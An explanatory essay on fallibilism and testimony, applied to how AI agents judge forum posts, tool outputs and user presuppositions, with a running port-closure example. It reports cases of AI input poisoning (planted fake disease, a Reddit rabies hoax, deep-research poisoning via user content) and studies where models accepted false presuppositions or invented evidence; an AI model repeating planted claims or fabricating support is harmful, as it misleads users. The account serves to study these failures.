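# Fallibilism and unreliable sources: how an AI agent should handle information that may be false or may be belief presented as fact

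## Fallibilism and the ways an input can mislead an agent

Fallibilism is the view that a belief can be justified, and can be knowledge, even if its justification does not guarantee its truth. Most philosophers who work in epistemology, the study of knowledge and the grounds for belief, hold some version of it today. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the word in the late nineteenth century.

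Fallibilism has found a practical use with AI agents. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task over several steps, such as reading text, calling other software, sending messages and making bookings. Nearly all its information is text that someone or something else produced, so it can read statements about a port or a bank balance but can't observe either directly. Some of these statements are false, some have no evidence behind them, and some are opinions stated as fact. Accepting every statement would lead the agent to act on hoaxes, but it would never act if it required proof first.

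### Fact, belief, justification, knowledge, credence

Suppose a lorry driver approaches a railway bridge with a clearance of 4.2 metres. A *fact* is something that is so, whether or not anyone thinks it, and the clearance is a fact. A *belief* is what someone takes to be so, and the driver believes the clearance is 4.2 metres. A claim is a statement that something is so, and *justification* is the grounds that make it reasonable to believe a claim. The driver's justification is that she read the figure off the sign. On the usual rough analysis, *knowledge* is a justified true belief, so the driver knows the clearance. *Credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Hers is 0.98, which leaves 0.02 for the possibility that the sign is wrong or outdated.

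Suppose a road crew resurfaced the approach last month and raised it by ten centimetres. Her belief is false, but she is exactly as justified as before. She reasoned correctly from good grounds, but those grounds did not guarantee that her belief was true.

An agent's "belief" can mean a claim that it treats as true when it answers or acts, and its "credence" can mean the probability it gives to that claim. Whether a language model has beliefs in the sense that a driver does is disputed, but little here depends on the answer.

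### From Peirce's word to the present thesis

The idea is older than the name. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that no number of observations can prove anything about a case nobody has yet observed. A port may have opened every weekday for ten years and still stay shut tomorrow, and no reasoning from its record can rule that out. A century earlier, René Descartes imagined an evil genius who plants beliefs in a person's mind, along with all the evidence for them. Descartes thought "I think, therefore I am" answered this doubt, but most later epistemologists have found the doubt more convincing than his answer. The thought experiment is less far-fetched for an agent with a search tool than for a person, because other people write the agent's evidence, and a few of them write it to deceive.

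The standard formulation of fallibilism is "All beliefs are only, at best, fallibly justified." It places the fallibility in the grounds for a belief because the more obvious wording, "All beliefs are fallible," invites misreadings, several of which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* corrects. The thesis is stronger than the truism that people make mistakes, since someone who is wrong about one thing might hold another belief that could not be wrong, but it is weaker than the claim that all beliefs are false. It also concerns people's grounds for belief rather than whether the facts could have been different. Australia has more than a thousand kangaroos and might have had none, but that doesn't show that anyone's grounds for believing in them are fallible.

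This wording is hard to apply to arithmetic. Two and two cannot fail to make four, so it is unclear how anyone's grounds for believing it could leave room for error. The encyclopedia's answer is to look at how the person came to the belief. A pupil might have learned the sum by rote from a teacher who was wrong about much of the rest of mathematics. Her belief is true and could not have been false, but learning it that way could easily have given her a false belief instead, and that is enough to make her justification fallible. This amendment is perhaps the most useful part of the doctrine for agents, because it directs their attention from the claim itself to how they received it.

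### Why fallibilism is not scepticism

A sceptic can use fallibilism to argue that nobody knows anything. The argument is that knowledge requires conclusive justification and no belief has it, so no belief is knowledge. Fallibilists agree that no belief has conclusive justification but deny that knowledge requires it.

The saying "if you know it, you can't be wrong" is true in the sense that a false belief is never knowledge. Fallibilists can accept this, since they allow that plenty of beliefs are true. The saying makes the sceptic's first premise tempting because it can also be taken to mean that nobody can know a thing unless their grounds rule out every possibility of error. Only this second reading supports the sceptic, and it is the same as the premise in dispute.

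The sentence "I know that it's raining, though I could be mistaken" sounds wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most epistemologists think the oddity comes from the act of saying it. They compare it to G. E. Moore's sentence "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is", which no one can sensibly assert even though both halves can be true together. A minority of philosophers still defend accounts on which knowledge has to be infallible. Fallibilists have been looking since Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper for an exact account of what knowledge requires besides truth and fallible justification, and they are still looking.

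An agent doesn't need to settle any of this. For example, a student wonders whether she passed an exam. She worked hard, and her earlier marks were good. From her evidence she can conclude that *if* she passed, her belief that she passed is knowledge. But the evidence doesn't settle whether she passed, and she can find out only by getting more evidence. An agent in the middle of a task is always in the same position. It cannot compare a claim with the truth directly, so asking whether the claim is knowledge gives it nothing to act on beyond how good the grounds are, which it can already express as a credence.

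Even if no claim is certain, some claims are better justified than others. Credences of 0.999 and 0.6 both fall short of 1, but if they are well calibrated, a thousand claims held at 0.999 will contain about one error and a thousand held at 0.6 about four hundred. Nobody has to give up a claim merely because it can be doubted. A person who responds to both a port authority's notice and an anonymous joke by saying that nothing is certain has misunderstood fallibilism, and so has a designer whose agent prints the same disclaimer under every answer. The grounds for a claim need grounds of their own, which starts a regress, but the regress applies equally to every claim, so it is no reason to treat the notice and the joke as equally doubtful.

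### The channels through which claims arrive

A source is anything that delivers a claim, and a report is the act of delivering it. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for learning something from what others say. People rely heavily on testimony, and a language-model agent relies on it for almost everything, through six channels.

Before a model begins any task, it has already absorbed a large number of claims from its training data, the text developers use to build it. These claims become separated from their sources and dates. A model may state the depth of a harbour, for example, without any indication of which page gave the figure or in what year it was correct.

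Users supply claims along with instructions, and sometimes inside a question. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters working with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled. The question presupposes the false claim without asserting it, so an agent that tries to explain why Ukraine did it has already accepted the claim. Every chatbot in the test rejected the premise.

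Retrieval fetches documents into a model's input so that it can answer from them, and anyone may have written those documents. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports how much deep-research agents, which run dozens of searches and write up the results, draw on forums, wikis and similar sites. Such sites made up 17 to 23 per cent of the addresses that three open systems retrieved over 176 questions, and 12.1 per cent of the citations in commercial systems. These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because one counts retrieved addresses and the other counts citations. Both measure how much of the evidence comes from user-written sites, not how much of it is false, since a good deal of what people post on forums is right.

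Outside observers often can't easily tell which of these channels a claim came through. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition, "bixonimania", and planted it in two blog posts and two preprints in early 2024. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she recalls leaving clues, including a statement that the whole paper was made up and a note thanking colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. She had designed the exercise to show her students how training data works, but the answers appeared only a few months after the posts, so the claim is at least as likely to have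 come through live web search as through training data.

Tool outputs come from software that the agent calls, such as a database, a calculator or a vehicle tracker. They look like measurements and often are, but they can still mislead the agent. A tracker may return a lorry's last known position with no sign that it is nine hours old, and a query with one wrong digit will return an accurate answer about the wrong container.

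An agent may also receive summaries and results from other agents. Sometimes it knows this, as when it delegates a search, but sometimes the material reaches it as an ordinary web page with no sign that an AI system wrote it. Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026) describes how its writer asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, for industry news and got details of a September 2025 Google search update that never took place. Both citations led to AI-generated posts on marketing agencies' blogs, so Perplexity was repeating something another AI system had made up.

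Last comes the agent's own memory, the notes that it stored during earlier tasks. These are easy to mistake for things the agent has established, when many of them are old reports from the other channels with the source left off. (An agent can also be wrong about its own abilities and reasoning, a separate problem from bad inputs.)

### Three faults in an input

An input from any of these channels can be false. For example, a manifest may give a container's weight as 18 tonnes when it is 21. The source may have been careless or dishonest, but it may also be reputable, like the sign at the bridge.

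An input can also be true even though its source had no good grounds for it. A dispatcher who has not checked the tracker tells a customer that the lorry has left, and luckily it has. The harm comes later, if the customer, or an agent tracking the dispatcher's reliability, counts the lucky guess as evidence that he is reliable. If he is normally careful and guessed only this once, the customer has good grounds for trusting him and ends up with a justified, true belief that rests on a guess. Gettier used examples like this to argue that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge.

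An input can also mislead an agent by wording a belief, guess or forecast as a fact. "Diesel will be cheaper next month" is worded like "diesel was cheaper last month", but nobody has seen next month's prices. The speaker may have good reasons and may turn out to be right, but the wording doesn't show that this is a judgement or how firmly the speaker holds it. An agent that records the sentence as a fact gives it a certainty the speaker may not have meant to claim.

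These faults can occur together, but they call for different remedies. To detect a false claim, the agent has to compare it with other evidence about the world. To detect a groundless one, it has to ask how the source could have found out. With a disguised forecast, the agent must first recognise that the statement is a forecast, and checking today cannot settle whether diesel will be cheaper next month.

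A false claim can come to look like fact before it reaches an agent, as happened in June 2026. Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit forum for feeding absurdities to AI systems, circulated a joke that the US vice-president, JD Vance, had died of rabies. A site called WKNA49 then ran a story that President Trump had also died of rabies, after Robert F. Kennedy Jr. advised him that a bite from Vance would give him something like superpowers. DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes an AI summary above the search results, presented the deaths to users as fact. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the summary cited the WKNA49 story alongside an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked" and corrected the result. Schurter (2026), in *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben*, likewise describes the affair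 as targeted sabotage by Reddit users who wanted to draw attention to AI's weaknesses.

The claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies was false, and the people who started it did not believe it. By the time it reached DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, it was formatted as a news story that cited "sources familiar with the situation". Search Assist's summary then added a citation to an unrelated report from a real broadcaster. Neither the format nor the citation was evidence for the claim. Human readers can also misjudge a source. *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, a Tom's Guide article about weak source checking, calls WKNA49 "an official news channel", which seems to overstate its standing. False information can also mislead an AI system without deliberate sabotage. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview presented an April Fools' story about microscopic bees powering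 computers as fact. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) opens a discussion of AI errors with this example.

Such cases are memorable partly because they are ridiculous, and they are a poor guide to how often AI search fails. NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots and the AI summaries on search pages with 30 questions, each based on a false narrative that China, Iran or Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots debunked the narrative about three-quarters of the time. The search summaries, the kind of product that failed in the rabies case, did worse but still challenged it more than half the time. But in the same month, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, reported that several models had given its staff misinformation about false claims in circulation, in some cases after Full Fact had published a correction.

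### The port example

Most inputs are more mundane than the rabies example and harder to judge. Suppose that a haulage company uses an agent to manage its bookings. One shipment is due to go by lorry to a port tomorrow and leave by ship the same day. This evening the agent searches for traffic news and finds a drivers' forum where someone has written that the port will be closed tomorrow. The poster gives no reason or source, and the agent has no record of them.

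The agent can leave the booking alone or reroute the shipment through a more distant port. Rerouting costs extra whether or not the first port closes. Leaving the booking alone costs nothing extra if the port is open, but if it is closed, the shipment misses its ship, which costs considerably more than the detour.

The post may have any of the three faults. The port may open as usual. The driver may have guessed from a quiet road and be right only because a storm he has not heard about will close the port. Or he may have heard talk of a strike, thought it likely to go ahead, and written "will be closed" where he meant "I expect it to close". The post may also have none of these faults, if he has read an official notice and is passing it on correctly. It would read the same in every case. The agent has observed only that someone posted it, and has to choose before the lorry sets off.

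## Telling a statement of fact from a statement of belief

A speaker's wording often shows how firmly they hold a claim or where they got it, but it is a much weaker guide to whether the claim is true. If the driver had written "I reckon the port will be closed tomorrow", the wording would have suggested some uncertainty. "A guard told me the port will be closed tomorrow" would have identified a source. The driver's actual post has no such wording.

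### Factive verbs, hedges and evidentials

A writer who uses a *factive* verb, such as "know", "realise" or "regret", takes for granted that the clause after it is true. For example, "the dispatcher knows that the port is closed" tells the reader that the port is closed as well as what the dispatcher thinks. Linguists test for this by negating the sentence or turning it into a question. Someone who writes "The dispatcher doesn't know that the port is closed" or "Does the dispatcher know that the port is closed?" still takes the closure for granted. *Non-factive* verbs, such as "believe", "think" and "say", don't commit the writer in this way, so "The dispatcher believes that the port is closed" can be true even if the port is open.

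Writers can be wrong about the claims they vouch for. If someone writes "everyone knows the port is closed", an agent can infer from "knows" that the writer treats the closure as settled, but it still has to find out whether the port is closed.

A non-factive verb such as "thinks" can hint that the belief is false. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) used short stories in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it, sometimes while the first is away. People and 41 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) completed a last line that began either "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". Both groups were more inclined to give John a false belief after "thinks" than after "looks for", probably because writers who agree with John tend to say that he knows. An agent may take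 the hint into account, but it reflects the writer's opinion of John's belief and adds no new observation of the book.

A *hedge*, such as "probably", "I'm 80 per cent sure" or "it looks as if", marks a claim as less than certain. The most common English hedge, "I think", is ambiguous. It can describe the speaker's state of mind, but someone who is asked about a port and answers "I think it's closed" is usually making a less confident claim about the port.

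An *evidential* marks how the speaker got the information, as in "I was told", "I read online" or "apparently". Hedges and evidentials often occur together, but an evidential can also strengthen a claim, as "the harbour master told me" does. Turkish has verb suffixes that serve as evidentials. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, cites an experiment with these suffixes in which the credibility of the source affected people consistently, while its effect on language models was unstable and often reversed.

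Jhang's own experiment was in English. Models read a short description and estimated the probability of a hypothesis about it. In a separate call, they estimated it again with an extra sentence that human annotators had labelled as making the hypothesis more or less likely. The extra sentence followed either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". It moved the probabilities in the right direction by 16.1 to 28.9 points on average, depending on the model and how the experimenter called it. In 13 of 15 set-ups, the movement was 2.0 to 8.9 points smaller after "Someone said that". So most models do respond to hearsay wording, but not always with a sensible discount, because in several set-ups the anonymous wording also made models move in the wrong direction more often. The experiment cannot show whether the discount was the right size, since the annotators labelled only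 directions.

### Presuppositions hidden in questions

A *presupposition* is something a speaker takes for granted without asserting it. Factive verbs introduce presuppositions, and questions often contain them too. Someone who asks "Why is the port closed tomorrow?" or "When did they decide to close the port?" takes the closure for granted.

Accepting what a speaker takes for granted is called *accommodation*, and it is usually sensible. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, give the example of someone who says "I have to take my dog to the vet". Listeners who didn't know about the dog add it to what they know about the speaker. They are less likely to do so for "I have to take my penguin to the vet".

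The presuppositions in their experiment were closer to the penguin example. They wrote 1,104 questions in German, each falsely presupposing that a politician had been at a rival party's conference. One asked whether the right-wing AfD resented the fact that its co-chair had held a language course at the conference of the centre-right CDU. Llama-3-8B answered that the party had taken it badly and that some members had criticised it. GPT-4o rejected the false presupposition in 84 per cent of its answers, Llama-3-8B in about 16 per cent and Mistral-7B in 2 per cent. GPT-4o accepted the presupposition most often when a factive verb triggered it.

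Those models are old, and two of them are small. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested models available in December 2025, including some that write out their reasoning before they answer. They turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into queries at five strengths, from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim with citations. The reasoning models left 26 to 42 per cent of the false claims unchallenged overall, and 37 to 70 per cent at the strongest wording. Reasoning raised accuracy over the whole set by only 2 to 11 points.

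The figures for the strongest wording are hard to interpret, because a model that writes a one-sided article on request may be obeying an instruction rather than accepting a claim, and the test cannot separate the two. But obedience doesn't excuse all of the failures. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 of them by hand and found that in 57 per cent the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning and supported the false claim anyway, and in about 12 per cent it invented evidence. The chatbots in NPR's test all rejected the false premise about the monastery, but their task was easier in at least one respect, since nobody was demanding an article that blamed Ukraine.

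An agent can extract every presupposition from a question and check it, but weak fact-checking will reject some true presuppositions along with the false ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that, for this reason, methods of this kind that do better on questions with false presuppositions tend to do worse on ordinary questions. Benchmarks understate this problem because they contain far more false presuppositions than real questions do. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions contain a false presupposition, and a checker rejects 90 per cent of the false ones and 10 per cent of the true ones. It will correct 45 users rightly and 95 wrongly, so about two-thirds of its corrections will be mistakes.

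An agent can avoid some of these mistakes by recording a user's presupposition as an unchecked claim, without accepting it or contradicting the user. If a user asks why the port is closed tomorrow, the agent can write down "the user assumes the port is closed tomorrow" and look for a notice of closure before looking for the reason.

### Bare assertions

"The port will be closed tomorrow" is a bare assertion, with no hedge, no verb of belief and no indication of the speaker's source. People use bare assertions for what they have seen or worked out, what they expect, and what they merely feel strongly about.

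A bare assertion commits its speaker to something, which is why Moore's sentence "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds odd. Philosophers disagree about what the commitment is. Some think people should assert only what they believe, and others think people should assert only what their evidence supports. If drivers on a forum follow the first rule, an agent can treat a flat statement there as good evidence that the poster believes it, but as poor evidence that he has evidence for it.

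*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used Moore's sentence to test whether 12 language models reason about a speaker in this way. The models mostly recognised that the sentence was odd. They accepted it far more often when the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, by 53 points with reasoning on and 40 with it off. This was correct, because a person who recites, quotes or jokes isn't vouching for anything. The models did less well at inferring a speaker's state of mind from a sentence. They attributed Moore's sentence to speakers who, according to the same models, would not have said it. Their written reasoning suggested that they were applying a remembered rule about Moore's paradox.

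This is indirect evidence about forum posts, which are much more ordinary than Moore's sentence. Still, it is a reason not to design an agent on the assumption that the model will take the speaker into account unprompted. The agent should explicitly ask how the person could know what they claim.

It is sometimes easy to tell whether a statement reports a fact or a belief. A driver who writes "the port is closed" from the queue at the gate can see that it is. A dispatcher who writes "the lorry has left" may have watched it go, or may have inferred it from an empty loading bay. "Most drivers are avoiding the port" is likely to be an impression from a few conversations, because probably nobody has counted. "The port is badly run" is an evaluation. Waiting times and accident records are relevant to it, but two people could agree on all of those and still disagree about whether the port is badly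 run.

The driver's post is about tomorrow, so it can only be a forecast or a repeated announcement. If the port authority posted the same sentence, it would be announcing a decision that it could later reverse, because the authority decides whether the port opens. The agent can't tell the two statements apart by their wording, which is identical. It also can't rely on tense, since people say "the port is closed tomorrow" as readily as "the port will be closed tomorrow".

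Direct measurements of how well models tell fact from belief are hard to find. In a study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025), journalists graded more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, partly on whether they distinguished opinion from fact. The study's well-known figure of 45 per cent counts answers with a significant problem of any kind, not only those that confused opinion with fact.

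### Recording a belief and judging a claim

Suppose a customer writes "I believe the port shuts at six", but it shuts at eight. An agent should record it as true that she believes this, and separately judge whether the belief is correct. Her belief explains why she asked for an afternoon slot, and the actual closing time lets the agent offer her an evening one.

KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation) is the best-known test of whether models can tell statements of fact from statements of belief. It has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with results for 15 models, and the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 24. In the task that attracted most attention, a user states "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true, because the user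 has just said so. GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2 per cent of the time when X was true and 64.4 per cent when X was false.

Other models showed the same pattern. The journal's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Nature Asia, 2025), reports that models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one. For earlier models, the figure was 38.6 per cent. When the belief was someone else's ("Mary believes that"), the newer models were only 1.6 per cent less accurate on false beliefs than on true ones. This is fairly reassuring for an agent that reads documents, where most beliefs belong to third parties.

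The result shows that models fail to acknowledge that a person holds a belief, not that they mistake beliefs for facts. The models went wrong because they corrected the user's false belief instead of answering the question. James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*. A user tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10 per cent of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT explains that the figure is a myth.

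The paper's title could lead readers to the opposite conclusion, and some coverage reached it. According to Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, the models "systematically failed to correct the false belief", which is nearly the reverse of what happened. Suzgun and colleagues did find another KaBLE result that comes closer to credulity. GPT-4o rejected 72.4 per cent of false statements when the user introduced them with "I know", compared with 83.6 per cent without that wording, so the factive verb seemed to make the model more willing to accept a falsehood.

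The models are also old. GPT-4o, the earliest of the models the study classes as "newer", came out in May 2024. Its result of 64.4 per cent is evidence that language models can make this kind of error, but a poor estimate of how often current ones do.

### Fact-checking when nobody asked for it

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (August 2026), Nguyen and Salim tested 10 open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families on the same task. They used 500 true and 500 false statements and replaced "believe" with each of 18 expressions, so a question might be "I vaguely remember that X. Do I vaguely remember that X?"

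The expression made a large difference. On average, the models were more accurate on true statements than on false ones by 50 points with "I vaguely remember", 49 with "I am certain" and 28 with "I believe". With "I seriously doubt", they were 14 points more accurate on false statements. Stated percentages had little effect up to "I am 80% confident", but at 100% the five largest models' accuracy on false statements fell by 18 to 48 points.

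Nguyen and Salim's diagnosis is *task confusion*, in which the model answers whether X is true when asked whether the user believes X. This explains the reversal for "seriously doubt" rather well. A model that finds X false will agree that the user doubts it, because doubt is the right attitude to a falsehood, so it will reach the correct answer for the wrong reason. The models' written reasoning also supports the diagnosis. Accuracy on false statements was 25.1 per cent when the reasoning mainly checked the facts and 75.8 per cent otherwise.

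They then added an instruction to the question. For the four positive belief verbs ("believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain"), accuracy on false statements was 48.3 per cent without an instruction, 80.7 per cent when the instruction forbade fact-checking and 37.2 per cent when it required fact-checking. A model that couldn't represent the user's belief would be unlikely to improve so much after one sentence of instruction, so the models seem to have that ability.

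However, the instruction both forbade fact-checking and reminded the model that the question was about the user's stated belief. A third version, which allowed fact-checking, contained a similar reminder, and accuracy under it rose to 56.8 per cent, so some of the improvement may come from the reminder. Another weakness is that the correct answer is always yes. When the researchers moved "Yes" between options A, B and C, accuracy did not collapse. This rules out a preference for the first option, but not a general readiness to agree once the model has been told to stop checking.

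They also tried intervening inside the models by reducing attention (the weight a model gives to each part of its input) to the statement while the model wrote its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false statements from 59 to 71 per cent and barely affected the model's ability to judge whether the statements were true. In the other nine models, it did little or nothing, or made things slightly worse.

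The ten models also varied widely around the average. With "believe", the gap was 3 points for Gemma 3 27B and 61 for Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B. Qwen is the newer of the two, so a designer can't assume that the next release will fix the problem. Nguyen and Salim tested only single-turn conversations and no closed frontier models, and all their statements came from KaBLE.

An agent should first record what the speaker believes, without checking it, and then separately check whether the claim is true, regardless of who believes it. Instructing it to do only the first step would leave it worse off than before, because it would note that the customer believes the port shuts at six and never tell her that it shuts at eight.

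### What to extract from a sentence

In the first step, the agent should briefly record the claim, the speaker, the speaker's attitude toward the claim, the stated basis for it and the date.

An agent may need more than one record for a single sentence, because different sources can vouch for different parts of it. *Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) gives the example "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers." The writer vouches that the company said this, but leaves open whether it is true. The company vouches for the phasing out. An agent that records only "Trurit is phasing out legacy routers" treats the company's statement about itself as a fact reported by the writer.

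Models from early 2025 had difficulty with this distinction. Murzaku and Rambow asked seven of them to list the events in news sentences and say how committed each source was to each event. On a scale where 100 means finding every item and adding no wrong ones, the best scores were 78.9 for the author's own commitments and 25.3 for those of sources mentioned in the text. The second score understates the models' ability, because scoring required exact matches and many errors were about what counts as an event. But the largest group of errors, 123 of 326, were mismatched sources, where the model often credited the author with what someone else had said. Another 53 were wrong labels, such as treating an offer to buy something as a purchase.

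Suppose the driver's post is dated Tuesday afternoon and the agent reads it on Tuesday evening. The table shows the record for his actual words and for three other things he might have written. Every row has the same date entry, "posted Tuesday, about Wednesday".

| Wording | Content | Speaker | Attitude | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The port will be closed tomorrow." | Port closed on Wednesday | Unknown forum user | Flat assertion | None |
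| "I reckon the port will be closed tomorrow." | Port closed on Wednesday | Unknown forum user | Hedged ("I reckon") | None |
| "A guard told me the port will be closed tomorrow." | Port closed on Wednesday | A guard, according to an unknown forum user | Guard: flat assertion, as relayed. User: reports it without vouching for it | The guard's word |
| "Anyone know why the port is closed tomorrow?" | Port closed on Wednesday | Unknown forum user | Takes it for granted | None |

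The content is identical in all four rows, so an agent that stored only the content would lose every difference between them. Hedges are especially easy to lose when an agent condenses its notes, so the record quotes the driver's own words. The content should also be no more precise than the post. The driver didn't specify whether "closed" means that the gates are shut to lorries or that no ships can leave, or whether it applies to one terminal or all of them.

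The date matters because "tomorrow" means the day after the driver wrote the post, not the day after the agent found it. If he had posted on Monday, "tomorrow" would have meant Tuesday, and the post would have given the agent no reason to worry about Wednesday's booking. If a search result shows the text without its date, the agent can't tell which day he meant.

"None" under stated basis means that the driver gave no basis, though he may have one. A model completing the entry may add something plausible, such as "local drivers report", which would make one post look like reports from several people. If the agent notes its own guesses about how he could know, it should keep them separate from the record and label them as guesses. These guesses are useful because each suggests something to check, such as a notice on the port authority's website, a union's strike announcement or a storm warning.

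## Why a source's justification is hard to judge

The record of the driver's post lists his stated basis as "None", so the agent has to work out whether he had any grounds for his claim. *Source reliability*, how often a source's reports on a kind of question are true, is only indirect evidence of whether it has grounds for a particular report. A port official with an excellent record may be guessing tonight while a forum user who is usually wrong is reading the closure notice.

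A source's overall accuracy may not match the reliability of any single report it makes. Suppose the official checks nine claims in ten and guesses the rest. He is right 99 per cent of the time when he checks and 55 per cent when he guesses, or about 95 per cent overall. That figure is too low for the claims he has checked and far too high for his guesses.

Knowing whether the source was in a position to find out would help. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines someone resting in a parked car with their eyes shut while a voice nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. The listener can reasonably believe the voice until they look up and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. An agent reading a forum can't observe the person posting. It can search for signs that the driver was near the port, such as a photograph of the gate, but the photograph also comes from a source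 the agent would have to judge.

### The regress and the problem of the criterion

If the driver says that a guard told him, the agent needs a reason to trust the guard. If the port's website lists the guard as staff, the agent then needs a reason to trust the website. This is the *regress* of justification. The chain of reasons must go on for ever, return to a claim it has already used, or stop at a claim with no further support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the same difficulty among witnesses. Bill vouches for Alice and Carly vouches for Bill, but then someone must vouch for Carly, either Alice or Bill again or somebody new.

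Philosophers have defended all three outcomes. Infinitists accept the endless chain, coherentists think beliefs can support one another, and foundationalists think some beliefs, such as those from perception, need no further support. An agent has to stop checking somewhere, because it must act before the lorry leaves in the morning. Its designer should choose the stopping points deliberately and write them down as assumptions. A good stopping point is a source whose mistakes somebody would soon notice, such as the company's own gate log.

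A related puzzle, the *problem of the criterion*, goes back to the ancient Greek sceptics. An agent needs some truths to test which sources are reliable, but it needs reliable sources to find truths. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm described two ways to start. A *particularist* begins with particular claims that seem clearly true and checks which sources got them right. A *methodist* begins with a rule, such as "trust official notices", and accepts whatever claims the rule supports. Chisholm preferred particularism but admitted that it begs the question against a sceptic.

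A designer who gives an agent a list of approved websites is a methodist, and one who tests websites on questions with known answers is a particularist. A fallibilist can do both and use each to correct the other. For example, if an approved website gets the date of a public holiday wrong, the designer has a reason to reconsider the list.

### Two positions on trusting what people say

*Reductionists* about testimony hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. They trace the view to Hume, who, according to Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), thought no kind of reasoning was more common or more useful than reasoning from testimony. His followers accept trust in testimony as long as it rests on experience.

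Their best argument is that the alternative makes people gullible. Anyone who can speak a language knows that people lie, guess and misremember, so a hearer who believes strangers without assessing them ignores relevant knowledge. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, calls the supposed right to do this "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating".

Fricker also requires less evidence of the hearer than some reductionists do. *Global* reductionists want evidence that testimony in general is reliable, but nobody has personally checked enough history or medicine to get it without relying on testimony. Fricker agrees that this project looks hopeless but defends *local* reductionism, which requires only evidence that this speaker is trustworthy about this utterance. Roughly, that means that if the speaker said it, it would be true. The evidence has to be about the speaker.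 If the agent already knows from the port authority that the port will close, it can infer that the driver is right, but it hasn't learned of the closure from him.

*Anti-reductionists* hold that a hearer may believe what someone says unless there is a reason for doubt. Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid held this view, and C. A. J. Coady defended it in the twentieth century. They argue that the reductionist's requirement would leave people with very little knowledge. A three-year-old has not checked her parents' record, but she seems to learn from what they tell her. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems entitled to follow the directions, despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger. Reid compared testimony to perception, since nobody proves that their eyes are reliable before using them. He thought people were naturally disposed to tell the truth, to believe what others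 say, and to sense when they should not trust a speaker.

Some anti-reductionists also cite research in social psychology to argue that people are poor at detecting false testimony. If so, monitoring speakers may protect hearers less than reductionists suppose. Other researchers dispute this reading of the evidence.

The reductionists' best counterexample involves a notebook dropped by aliens. It says, in what looks like English, that hungry tigers have eaten several of the aliens' friends. The reader has no reason to doubt this, but believing it would be irrational, because the reader also has no reason to think that aliens write truthfully, or even that their words mean what they would in English. Some philosophers therefore defend hybrid views. On one of these, the hearer needs some reason to trust the speaker, but a weak one is enough if the speaker is reliable.

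### An agent among millions of strangers

An agent that followed Fricker strictly would have to discard most of what it read, because it has no evidence about most of the writers. If it followed Reid instead, it would believe each post until it found evidence to the contrary, so it would keep believing a careful hoax that left none.

Default trust is also riskier on the web than on the street. Suppose 95 per cent of the posts on a forum are true. An agent reads the posts that match its search, and someone who wants to deceive it can write one to match. Much more than 5 per cent of what it reads could then be false. The same post may also reach thousands of copies of the same model, so a hoaxer has more to gain than someone who misdirects one traveller.

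The two positions are closer in practice, because an agent can give a stranger's claim a moderate credence instead of accepting or rejecting it. They still disagree about a source from a channel the agent knows nothing about. Here a designer should probably side with Fricker, because the case for default trust relies heavily on people who can't gather evidence first, such as small children. A designer can sample a forum and check the posts before an agent uses it.

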